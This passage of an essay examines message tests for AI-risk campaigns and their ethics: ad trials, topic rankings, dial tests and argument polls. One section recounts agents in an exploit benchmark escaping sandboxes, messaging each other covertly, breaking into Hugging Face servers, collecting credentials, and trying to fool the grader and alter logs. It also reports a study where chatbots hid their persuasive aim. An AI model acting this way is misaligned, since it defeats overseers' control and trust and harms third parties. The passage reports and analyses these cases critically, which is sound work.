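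LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a test of advertisements shown to 350,000 Facebook users within 30 kilometres of Birmingham, Cardiff or Oxford. The advertisements ran for a week before a local Extinction Rebellion talk, and each user saw one version, chosen at random. The text either told people to act, with the phrase "don't stand by idly", or made a softer request. The picture showed flooding, a protest or a diverse group of people. The study measured whether users clicked a link about attending the talk.

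Shreedhar says the urgent text did better than the polite version in every city and with every type of picture, and did best with a picture of a flood. But the effects were small in absolute terms. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Shreedhar et al. (2026) on “Tell don’t ask”*, the most successful combination got clicks from about 2% of people in the best city and about 1.5% in the other two. The urgent text therefore gained at most about two clicks per hundred people, and presumably fewer, because the polite version would have got some clicks too.

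In the trial, the polite advertisements attracted fewer clicks than the urgent ones. Shreedhar sums this up as "Asking nicely backfires", which is too strong. People who saw no advertisement had nothing to click, so the trial can't show that a polite invitation is worse than none.

### What people say they want and what moves them

The LSE summary describes the result as a mismatch between "stated and revealed preferences". In economics, people reveal a preference by choosing one thing over another, as when a shopper who praises brown bread always buys white. The Facebook users didn't choose between tones, because each of them saw only one. A click also doesn't show that a user liked the words that prompted it, since people often look at things they dislike.

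The focus groups and the Facebook users were also different people. About 98% of users ignored even the best advertisement, and those users may all have agreed with the focus groups about politeness. An advertiser can win a trial like this by appealing to a small minority, even if everyone else dislikes the advertisement.

The focus groups may have been predicting which message would motivate them. If so, the trial is good evidence that such predictions are unreliable, and a campaigner should trust the trial. But they may instead have been saying how they would like campaigners to speak to them, and click rates can't prove them wrong about that. A patient's request that her doctor not shout is reasonable even if a study shows that patients take more of their pills when doctors shout.

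Such a request deserves some weight, but campaigners don't have to follow it. People may also prefer not to hear bad news, and a campaigner who thinks her city will flood has to warn them anyway. The urgent version also places little burden on readers, since someone who dislikes "don't stand by idly" can scroll past it in a second. It was an open invitation from a well-known protest group to a talk, where people could hear the case for action and argue with it. Its tone is therefore easier to defend than it would be on a petition page, where the reader signs and leaves.

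Shreedhar's explanation of the result also helps the campaigners. She thinks the tone has to fit the situation, and that people stop believing an advertisement that shows a flood and then asks nicely. If she is right, the urgent wording worked partly by giving readers relevant information about how serious the speaker thought the problem was. A neighbour who knows that your house is on fire and says "you might like to consider leaving" misleads you by tone. However, the trial measured clicks and not beliefs, so her explanation remains a plausible guess.

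The advertisements did worst in Cardiff, even though it faces a higher risk of flooding than the other two cities. This fits less well with the idea that people were responding to reasons, though three cities are too few to show much. Shreedhar suggests that people respond to a risk only if they know about it and connect it with climate change.

### What a click shows

Glessmer points out that some people may have clicked out of curiosity or to confirm a prejudice. Others may have already agreed with Extinction Rebellion. Shreedhar says her team couldn't measure attendance.

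An advertisement that gets more clicks may not bring more people to an event. Suppose a campaign tests an urgent and a polite advertisement for a talk. The urgent one gets 20 clicks per thousand people, and one in 20 of those who click comes to the talk. The polite one gets 12 clicks per thousand, but one in six comes, so it brings in twice as many people. These numbers are invented, but a campaign could find the real ones by giving each advertisement its own sign-up link and checking names at the door. To learn whether the talk persuaded anyone, it would also need to ask people's opinions before and afterwards.

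Clicks also don't count the people an advertisement annoyed. Judged by clicks, an advertisement that attracts two people in a hundred and irritates thirty will beat one that attracts one and irritates nobody. Campaigners need to convey urgency without putting people off, which Shreedhar calls the mobilisers' dilemma. Her trial measured only how many people the advertisements attracted. Only the focus groups could have picked up the irritation, so they are still worth listening to even though they predicted the clicks badly.

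An AI campaigner who copied the trial would have trouble finding a picture. A photograph of a flood shows a real example of a harm that scientists expect more of. Nobody can photograph human extinction, so the campaigner would have to use an invented image, such as a menacing robot, or a picture of some harm that AI has already done.

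## Choosing which AI harm to talk about

A campaigner who can't find an honest picture of human extinction can talk about another harm instead. This is a bigger decision than whether to describe a bill as a "ban" or as "standards", since anyone can check those descriptions against the bill. A leaflet about lost jobs and a leaflet about extinction may both be accurate, and a campaigner who prints the first because it tests better is deciding what her readers will worry about.

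### What the American test found

The Seismic Foundation's October 2025 test mainly compared topics. Seismic wrote it up with the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. When Trippenbach and colleagues averaged the scores of the 18 messages by theme, jobs came first, children second and weapons of mass destruction third. Inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

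The researchers also varied how the messages made their case, for example by stressing a risk, pointing to a consensus or telling a story. They concluded that the theme matters more than the approach, because messages about jobs and children did well whichever approach they used.

With only three messages per theme, though, one bad draft can greatly lower a theme's average. The mental health message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score, though the other two messages averaged zero. To take invented numbers, if those two had each scored 0 and the therapist message −0.3, the theme would have averaged −0.1. Extinction could likewise have come last because its three messages were clumsy, so the result is stronger evidence against those messages than against the topic.

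The winning topic, jobs, also has a weakness. People in Seismic's focus groups cared about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about children had steadier scores than messages on any other theme and ranked second even among people without children.

### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues think people are badly equipped to respond to warnings about extinction because they push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers admit that they borrowed these ideas from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that these ideas apply to AI.

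Nuclear war is a difficult case for this explanation, and they address it in a footnote. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about a nuclear attack, with changing public opinion, although its subject was mass death. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions of people remembered the bombing of European cities. This explains why nuclear war felt more real than an AI takeover does. But it also suggests that people can face the thought of mass death when they believe it could happen, in which case the avoidance of death explains little.

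A simpler explanation is that most people think AI is unlikely to cause extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls that suggest this. A respondent who thinks extinction is unlikely can sensibly worry more about jobs and pick the message about them.

Whether the charge of manipulation is fair depends partly on which explanation is right. A campaigner who approaches people through another subject is helping them if a bias keeps them from taking in a warning they would otherwise accept, but she is bypassing their judgement if they have heard the warning and doubt it. Trippenbach and colleagues write that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the message of existential risk, but they haven't ruled out that people understood the message and disagreed.

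### From children's safety to rules about catastrophe

The test supports a larger plan in which campaigners would first mobilise people over harms they already care about. Politicians would then face complaints from parents, workers and others at the same time, and pass rules broad enough to deal with all of them. Some of those rules would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Trippenbach and colleagues illustrate this with suicides linked to chatbots. Concern about these deaths could lead to compulsory safety tests before a company releases a model, independent audits, legal liability, and protection for whistleblowers. A test of how a chatbot answers a desperate teenager is quite different from a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. But a regulator needs similar powers for both, such as the right to examine a model before its release.

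Concern about specific harms has contributed to broader political action before. In Britain, public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a great deal of self-harm material online, helped bring about the Online Safety Act of 2023, which also covers fraud and terrorism. Trippenbach and colleagues cite environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy supplies gradually merged into one political cause.

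AI may not follow the same course. Politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, and the industry might dismiss the whole campaign as a moral panic. This uncertainty makes it harder to excuse a misleading leaflet on the grounds that it could save lives, because the leaflet would certainly mislead people and might do nothing to prevent extinction.

The plan also assumes that campaigners need to approach AI indirectly to get people's attention, which was more plausible in 2025 than it is now. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports on a Chapman University survey from October 2026, in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or of not having enough money. AI might still rank lower when people are asked to name the country's biggest problems rather than what they fear. Politics and the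 economy are also the sort of familiar subjects that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend.

### Vivid stories of rare harms

The suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, led people to search for AI regulation in August 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the public's reaction partly to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They write that it leads people to think this kind of death is "more common than it may be in reality". In the same section, they write that campaigners "must use" this heuristic to interest the public in AI through subjects it already cares about.

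On the trickery account of manipulation, a campaigner who follows this advice literally is manipulating her readers, because she expects the story to make them overestimate how often chatbots contribute to suicides and relies on that overestimate to move them.

A more charitable reading is that she only wants people to think about AI more often. If AI really is dangerous, it deserves that attention, and she isn't tricking anyone. However, the same story that makes the subject memorable also makes the harm seem common, unless she adds something to prevent that.

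There is no reliable count of these deaths, so a leaflet that tells a family's story might need only one more sentence, saying that nobody knows how often this happens, to avoid misleading readers. The case for safety tests doesn't require the harm to be common. Aviation authorities change their rules after a single crash, and passengers don't conclude that planes crash all the time. If readers stopped supporting the tests after seeing the added sentence, their support had depended on the mistaken impression that these deaths were known to be common.

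A campaigner could find out by adding a survey question that asks readers to guess how many such deaths there have been. She would then compare the guesses of those who saw the extra sentence with those of readers who didn't.

### Unstated motives

Trippenbach and colleagues have a decent defence against the charge of manipulation. The harms they want to talk about are real, and the rules they propose would help address them. They also published their strategy, and the Centre for Future Generations put their summary on its website.

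Publication is the weakest part of this defence. It lets journalists and opponents find out what the campaigners are doing, and the AI super PACs were less open than that with voters in Utah. But a mother who signs a petition about chatbots outside a supermarket hasn't read a preprint on public mobilisation, and she assumes the campaigners are there because they are concerned about children.

They may well be, since someone can worry about both children and extinction. People also often cooperate for different reasons. A doctor might support a cycle lane because it will prevent heart attacks, but tell drivers that it will reduce traffic. If it does reduce traffic, the drivers have little reason to complain.

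The difficulty begins when one of the two aims is met without the other. Suppose AI companies respond to the petition by introducing parental controls that work well. The mother has what she asked for and stops campaigning. Trippenbach and colleagues list parental controls among the "shallow or symbolic interventions" that could satisfy the public without preparing governments for larger dangers. From their point of view the campaign has stalled, so they need her to stay angry about something that no longer worries her, or to start worrying about something they hadn't mentioned to her.

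This makes the strategy partly resemble Moti Gorin's story of Candidate Green, who campaigned on popular policies so she could cut emissions once in office. But Green did things that most of her supporters opposed, whereas few parents would object to a safety law because it also covered biological weapons. They might well object if the campaigners used the parents' signatures as evidence of support for halting AI development.

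Opposition to data centres raises the same problem more acutely. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) list planning refusals in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Edinburgh, and many campaigns by residents elsewhere. A campaigner who wants to slow AI down could join the residents and talk only about water. If the developer then offered to use recycled water, the residents might accept, and she would have to give up or find another complaint. The residents could reasonably say she should have told them at the start that no offer about water would satisfy her.

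Trippenbach and colleagues suggest part of the remedy. They want campaigners to present each harm as evidence that AI needs better regulation in general, and a campaigner who does that in public discloses much of her aim. She doesn't have to open with extinction, though some people who fear it think she should. Adding "We also work on larger dangers from AI, and these tests would help with those too" would let parents decide whether they mind. That might lose her some signatures, and she could run a message test to find out how many.

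### A British trial with a different winner

Social Change Lab tested a wider choice of harms. The group's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, describes a plan to compare harms such as job losses, surveillance, AI warfare and existential risk in eight groups of people. The final trial took place in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. The researchers registered their methods in advance and combined measures of participants' willingness to act into an index.

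Environmental harms came top with 100, and human extinction came last with 14. Jobs scored 58, well below first place. Set beside the American results, these scores show how far the winner depends on which topics the researchers include:

| Harm | Trippenbach and colleagues, United States, rank of six | Social Change Lab, Britain, index |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | 1st | 58 |
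| Children | 2nd | No separate score |
| Relationships | Not tested | 38 |
| Extinction or existential risk | 6th | 14 |

Extinction did badly in both tests, which is more convincing than either result alone because the countries, messages and methods all differed. The results don't agree on what a campaigner should talk about instead. The American researchers never tested the topic that did best in Britain, and the British score for relationships might have been higher if the text had been about children.

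An index of 100 doesn't mean everyone was ready to act. If the researchers gave the best topic 100 and scaled the others relative to it, even a score of 14 could come from a fairly modest difference in how people answered. More than a quarter of people signed the petition, but that overall share doesn't show which harm persuaded them. If the trial kept the eight groups in the proposal, each had about 430 people, and a gap of less than six percentage points between two groups' signing rates could easily be due to chance.

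The news can also change the ranking. Early in 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people, including children. In the week when the scandal drew the most attention, many more participants wrote that they were angry about children's safety. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly suspect that worries about global security raised the scores for weapons of mass destruction in their study.

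The Contentious Politics of AI Network draws a different lesson from Social Change Lab's research. It reports that AI-enabled warfare causes the greatest concern, and concludes that warfare is therefore the most likely to produce protests. But the trial gives a reason to doubt that inference. Safe to Say summarises its main finding as "salience ≠ mobilization", meaning that the harm people worry about most may not be the one they act on.

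### Changing minds and collecting signatures

A much larger British study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), directly examined the gap between opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 adults. Participants chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes while it tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. A comparison group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address.

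The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the conversations that changed opinions the most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

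These correlations are less decisive than the size of the study suggests. The study had thousands of participants but compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so the true relationship could still be fairly strong. The eight strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Earlier research on 317 message studies found that messages usually rank the same whether they are judged by opinions or behaviour, and the messages in those studies are more like a campaigner's leaflet than a chatbot conversation is. None of the petitions was about AI catastrophe.

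Even so, the results should worry anyone who hopes that signatures reward good arguments. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the model to concentrate on facts about the issue, it changed opinions more than most other strategies did. Yet in the second experiment it won the fewest signatures:

| Strategy in the second experiment | Increase in signing, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the strategies | 23.7 |
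| Helping people plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Leading people through a series of growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

A campaigner who kept whatever won the most signatures would gradually drop the facts. She would gain at most about seven more signatures per hundred people, because the factual conversations achieved more than two-thirds of the largest effect.

Some of the other strategies are more suspect than others. Helping a person decide when she will sign something she already supports is much like reminding her about a flu shot. Getting her to agree to a series of small statements, so that refusing to sign would feel inconsistent, puts pressure on her that has nothing to do with the petition. The experiment also involved hidden influence, because the researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone. The researchers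 explained this to participants after those who signed had given their names to campaign groups.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a likely reason for the split between opinions and signatures. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and gained signatures mainly from people who did. If this also holds for AI warnings, a topic can score well on willingness to act because it already has many supporters. That could partly explain why environmental harms scored highest in Britain, which had a large environmental movement long before chatbots.

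### Selecting for anger

Anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act in Social Change Lab's trial. The group had expected anger to matter. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), it listed five ingredients of a successful social movement, put grievances first and called anger the most obvious one. Research on climate activism has had similar results, which are more consistent for anger than for fear or sadness.

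Angrier participants were more willing to act, but they may have been angry because they already cared about the issue, so the correlation doesn't show that making a calm person angry will get her to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues tested something close to this by telling the model to arouse empathy and moral outrage. That strategy increased signing, but by less than helping people make a plan did.

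Suppose anger does work, and a campaigner starts choosing topics by how angry they make people. Unlike fear, which is a response to danger, anger is usually a response to wrongdoing. Her tests will therefore favour harms that come with someone to blame. A large danger with no obvious culprit will rank below a small danger with a clear one, so the ranking will be a poor guide to which harm is worst.

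The same pressure affects her wording once she has chosen a topic. "AI may replace many call-centre workers" is a forecast. "Tech billionaires are getting rich by taking your job" will probably make people angrier, but it adds a claim about motive and another about the reader's own future. An accuracy filter that checked only the size of a danger would miss both claims, so it would also have to check who did what and what they knew at the time.

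Anger can be justified. If a company ignored warnings that its chatbot was encouraging a child to harm himself, people should be angry, and a flat account of the case would understate how badly the company had behaved. People who think AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives have at least as much reason for anger. Perhaps messages about extinction would do better if they described a decision that someone made, though neither trial settles this.

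Anger that people already feel about something else is a harder case. Trippenbach and colleagues found that many respondents see AI as part of a system that makes life more pressured and less secure. The researchers treat this grievance as an opportunity for campaigners. Some of the anger at AI is justified, since AI may take jobs. But people in the United States were worried about their jobs when unemployment was only 4.2%, and rising prices had also made many of them anxious. A campaigner who encourages them to blame AI for their rent is exploiting a mistake, even if the message performs well.

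Anger can also divide the people a campaign needs. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on AI and automation with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and used real petitions on Change.org. They concluded that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. Testing a message on only one group of angry supporters wouldn't reveal this effect.

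### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Some critics want campaigners to stop talking about extinction for a different reason. They think it draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, recounted in *Big bang, low bar*, called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the editorial was right, a campaigner who switched from extinction to jobs would be correcting a distortion as well as improving her scores.

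*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

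This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among the dangers of AI. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of campaigning, since participants read only a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Those are limited. If a parliamentary committee has one afternoon for AI, any time it spends on extinction is time it can't spend on biased hiring software.

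The finding doesn't show that the Seismic strategy will work, either. That strategy depends on concern about jobs and children leading people to support rules against catastrophe, and Hoes and Gilardi showed only that concern about catastrophe doesn't reduce concern about other AI harms.

But Hoes and Gilardi's participants still cared about present harms after reading about catastrophe, which makes it harder to justify leaving extinction out. A campaigner who says parents would stop listening to her about chatbots if she mentioned her larger fear would need evidence that parents are different. She could get it by testing her leaflet with and without the line about extinction, and asking parents afterwards what they thought she wanted.

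## Dial tests with conservatives and liberals

A campaigner can warn about present harms to jobs and children and then work up to catastrophe in the same script. Engagious, an American firm that tests political and commercial messages, ran dial tests of such a script in the summer of 2026 and made two edits after the first round. One edit gave listeners better evidence and the other a claim that is harder to check, so together they complicate the charge of manipulation.

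### Who took part and what they heard

Engagious held the first round on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its memo on the results omits the number of participants, their dial scores and who paid for the tests. Its president, Rich Thau, has advised congressional leaders and presidential campaigns, according to Engagious' *Swing Voter Project*, a monthly series of focus groups. The firm runs that project with the American public broadcaster NPR (2026), but nothing connects NPR to the AI tests.

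Engagious doesn't name a client, so readers can't tell whether the firm or a client chose the policies in the script. This matters because Engagious writes as an advocate ("we argued that respondents should be worried").

The script that Engagious now recommends starts with current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It then describes an OpenAI model that broke out of a test, and moves on to future dangers: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI threatening humanity by itself. It ends with six policies. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, AI companies would have to report worrying incidents and keep a "kill switch", and the United States would tighten export controls on AI chips. States could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would get more say over data centres.

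Engagious had planned this order before the first round. The speaker would start with worries people already had, then use the credibility this gave her to raise the risk of catastrophe. That is partly reasonable, since a speaker who gets the facts right about data centres has shown some care. But being right about data centres is little evidence of whether AI could escape human control, and listeners who have been agreeing for several minutes may keep agreeing. The script is at least more open than a leaflet that mentions only children, because listeners hear about catastrophe before they learn what the speaker wants.

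In the first round, people supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Engagious kept working on the catastrophe passage anyway. A campaigner whose main fear is catastrophe has an honest reason to do so, because leaving it out would hide her motive. But she can't excuse exaggerating the danger by saying that the policies would fail otherwise.

The groups also preferred some of the more informative wording. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men objected that American rules wouldn't bind China, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. None of the six policies is such an agreement, so the script leaves this reasonable objection unanswered.

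### An event in place of testimony

Liberals found the first script's warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The conservatives had a point. These men know a lot about AI, but they also sell it, so a listener can't easily tell a sincere warning from a boast about how powerful the product is.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Engagious writes that "conjecture in Round 1 became reality in Round 2". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

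This edit gave listeners a better reason to worry. To accept Altman's forecast, they have to trust his judgement about the future, but they can look up an event and ask what happened, who allowed it and whether it could happen again.

The improvement is smaller than it seems. Focus group participants who hadn't heard the story before had to trust the script, and much of the information about the incident comes from OpenAI, which Altman runs. Still, OpenAI's admission that its models attacked another company is more credible than Altman's prediction, because the admission is embarrassing. Hugging Face had also reported the break-in before it knew whose model was responsible.

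Engagious attributes the edit partly to luck, saying that the incident's "full extent" became known between the two rounds. But OpenAI (2026) had admitted its models' role on 21 July, a week before the first round. OpenAI gave more detail on 5 August in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, used the talk to reconstruct events going back to May. Since the basic story was public before the first round, the conservatives' doubts may have contributed as much as the news to the decision to add the incident to the script.

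### Checking the story

Engagious sums up the incident as a model "escaping its 'sandbox,' hacking others, and engaging in deception". A sandbox is an isolated computer where a model can run code without affecting anything outside it. OpenAI was using sandboxes for ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

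The models worked as agents, able to run programs and take many steps without a person directing them. Agents stuck on these tasks found a flaw in a service meant only to supply them with software packages, and used it to reach the internet. They also used the service to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Then they searched for the answers on other companies' computers.

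OpenAI reports in its technical account that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that an autonomous AI system carried out the attack. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets.

The first two parts of Engagious' summary are therefore accurate. If anything, "a model" is an understatement, because two models took part. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes.

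"Deception" is true in a narrow sense. Some agents tried to get the automated grader to accept their tasks as properly solved, and tried to tamper with the logs, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. Someone who hears that a model escaped and then deceived will probably picture it lying to its makers. "It tried to trick the software that was marking its test" would be clearer and only a little longer. OpenAI published this finding on 26 August, six days after the last group met, so the scriptwriters may not have known about it.

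The summary also omits the conditions of the test. OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had reduced their usual safeguards to see how capable they were. Shea-Blymyer, an outside expert, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the test was a little like locking a student in a room with instructions to do bad things, then coming back after the weekend to find the room empty. When OpenAI later added the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. A listener would therefore be wrong to conclude that the chatbot on her phone is just as likely to do this.

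But some of the missing details don't make the story less alarming. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. An internal team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and in late June on-call staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised there was no need to stop it. After the agents reached the internet again on 8 July, OpenAI took 11 days to raise the alarm. A fuller account might frighten people just as much, though more of their concern would be about how the company ran its tests.

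### How far one incident supports a forecast

An incident is evidence for a coming catastrophe to the extent that it was more likely to happen if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Suppose a listener starts with a 2% estimate, which is odds of 2 to 98. She thinks the Hugging Face incident was three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe. Her new odds are

3 × (2 / 98) = 6 / 98,

or a probability of about 6%. That is a large change, but she should still think that catastrophe is unlikely. If she thinks the incident was only 1.2 times as likely, her estimate barely rises, to about 2.4%.

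People who favour a large factor can point out that the agents found a new way onto the internet within days of OpenAI's repairs. Some also strayed from their assigned tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the whole group. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot". Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* concludes that powerful AI systems can be difficult to contain.

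There are also good reasons for a smaller factor. The models were pursuing what OpenAI calls "a rather narrow testing goal", and some agents declined to join in, one of them calling the attack "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. Staff shut the test down once they understood what was happening. OpenAI describes the case as an "outlier scenario" that depended on impossible tasks, very persistent models and the messages between them, though the company has an obvious interest in describing it that way.

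The incident is most useful for refuting the objection that a model could never get out of a test and attack strangers except in a film. Some people in the first round apparently held a similar view, since Engagious says they had taken the future dangers for "fearmongering". But the incident doesn't show that an AI system could kill millions of people, or that one would try.

The story is also much stronger evidence for some of the script's three future dangers than for others. It bears directly on AI acting by itself, and somewhat on people using AI to cause harm, since a criminal could use the same skills. It has little to do with people using AI to control others. Yet Engagious reports that after the story the "future problems" in general no longer seemed implausible. If listeners became more worried about all three, the story persuaded them of more than it supports.

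The film references may have added to this. The second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Star Trek* and others. Fortune (2026) made the comparison too. These agents were trying to pass a test, so they more closely resemble the spaceship's computer in *2001*, which kills astronauts who threaten its mission, than the machines in *Terminator*, which want to wipe out humanity.

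The incident supports some of the six policies without any forecast of catastrophe. Incident-reporting rules might have made OpenAI take the warning signs in May more seriously. The case for a kill switch is weaker, because OpenAI was able to stop the agents but didn't realise it should. A campaigner could make both points to someone who finds the idea of human extinction absurd.

### From "dumber" to "dehumanizing"

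The first script also included the claim that AI is making people dumber. This claim did poorly because participants who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber, although they worried about children's education. Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, especially with liberals.

Researchers could test the first claim by assigning some adults to use AI for their work for six months and others to do without it, then comparing how well both groups solved problems unaided. The participants' own impressions are weak evidence either way, since people may not notice their skills fading. Engagious dropped the claim because the audience rejected it, and doesn't mention any research on whether it was true.

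It's much harder to say what would count against the claim that AI is dehumanising. One listener may think of a lonely man who talks only to a chatbot, another of software that rejects job applicants before anyone reads their letters, and a third of songs with no singer. If all three turn their dials up, the firm records broad agreement, even though they agreed with different things.

That doesn't make the claim false or meaningless. "Slavery is dehumanising" is true, though it's a moral judgement that no experiment could establish. Some people's deepest objection to AI may well be that it treats human beings as replaceable, and a campaign that mentioned only measurable harms would misrepresent them. Vagueness doesn't guarantee approval, either. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* found that one of the two statements American voters agreed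 with most was a sweeping claim that AI works against the working man, "his liberty and his worth". But only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's equally sweeping statement that AI may be the best thing our civilisation has created, and 31% disagreed.

The worry is that, after people gave a reason for doubting the first claim, the firm chose a replacement to which that reason doesn't apply. Someone can say "I use AI and I'm no stupider", but she can't use her own experience to refute the charge that AI is dehumanising until the speaker explains what that means. A better edit would have kept the claim specific. The script could have said that children who let AI write their essays may not learn to write. That fits the participants' worries, and schools could check it. Or the script could have kept "dehumanising" and followed it with the example of the job applicants.

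When people doubted the Hugging Face story, Engagious added evidence. But it chose both edits in the same way, by finding a passage that people didn't respond well to and trying another, and a rising line on the dial looks the same in either case. On Michael Klenk's account, even the better edit would be manipulative if Engagious cared only about the line. Someone who judges the message itself can approve of the Hugging Face edit and object to the other one. To catch the other one, a campaign would need to check whether each new draft is accurate and also ask what could show it to be wrong.

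### Two scripts by one firm

It isn't clear how much either edit helped, because Engagious made both at once and also added the remarks about Hollywood. In a group of eight, one person turning the dial from 50 to 90 raises the average by five points. The firm also didn't randomly assign people to the old and new scripts, and the second groups met about two weeks or more after the first. Differences between the participants, or news in the intervening weeks, could therefore explain some of the improvement.

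A randomised experiment could separate the effects of the two main edits by testing four scripts, each pairing either the executives or the incident with either "dumber" or "dehumanising". The researchers could also ask participants whether OpenAI had told the models to attack Hugging Face, whether the usual safeguards were on, and whom the models tried to deceive.

Engagious also played an optimistic script, which it apparently wrote itself, about what AI could do for health, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of its promises, and they rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Engagious concludes that the script "contained a wide variety of weak arguments". This is useful to know if AI companies rely on those arguments, but the companies can test theirs too. A more modest script about hospital appointments, closer to the text that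 did best in Teneo's British trial, might have been much more persuasive against the safety script.

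## Tests of arguments, with and without the other side

Listeners in a dial test can approve or disapprove of a script, but they don't hear objections to it. Some researchers have instead shown people arguments about AI risk in steps that readers can accept or reject one at a time, and a few have also shown the objections. This seems more respectful of people's reasoning than testing slogans against each other, but researchers can just as easily use it to find which argument frightens the most readers.

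### Ten arguments and one about music

In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, published by the research group AI Impacts in 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young set out each argument as a short chain of premises. The "catastrophic tools" argument is that some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, and that developing AI endangers humanity because AI will speed up their development and put them in more people's hands. The "second species" argument is that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, and that AI would come to dominate humans for the same reason.

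Grace and Young list counterarguments under each argument. One is that developing a catastrophic technology may not make anyone likely to use it. Another is that it isn't clear that elephants have dominated beetles, even though elephants are much more intelligent.

They then tried the arguments on about 570 Americans in four polls, including 500 in the main poll. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace calls the exercise "small and scrappy". Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or "substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated this likelihood again.

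One of the eleven texts was a decoy. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it ranked third from bottom at raising their estimates of the risk. They may have meant that it made a good case about music, but a campaigner who chose an argument by its rating could still have picked the decoy. Individual answers were also hard to interpret. For example, one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

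### Estimates with and without objections

In the first poll, Grace and Young printed the counterarguments under each argument. Most people who changed their estimates lowered them, so the researchers cut the counterarguments from later polls.

| Poll | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with counterarguments (40 people) | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Main, without counterarguments (500 people) | 20% | 15% | 65% |

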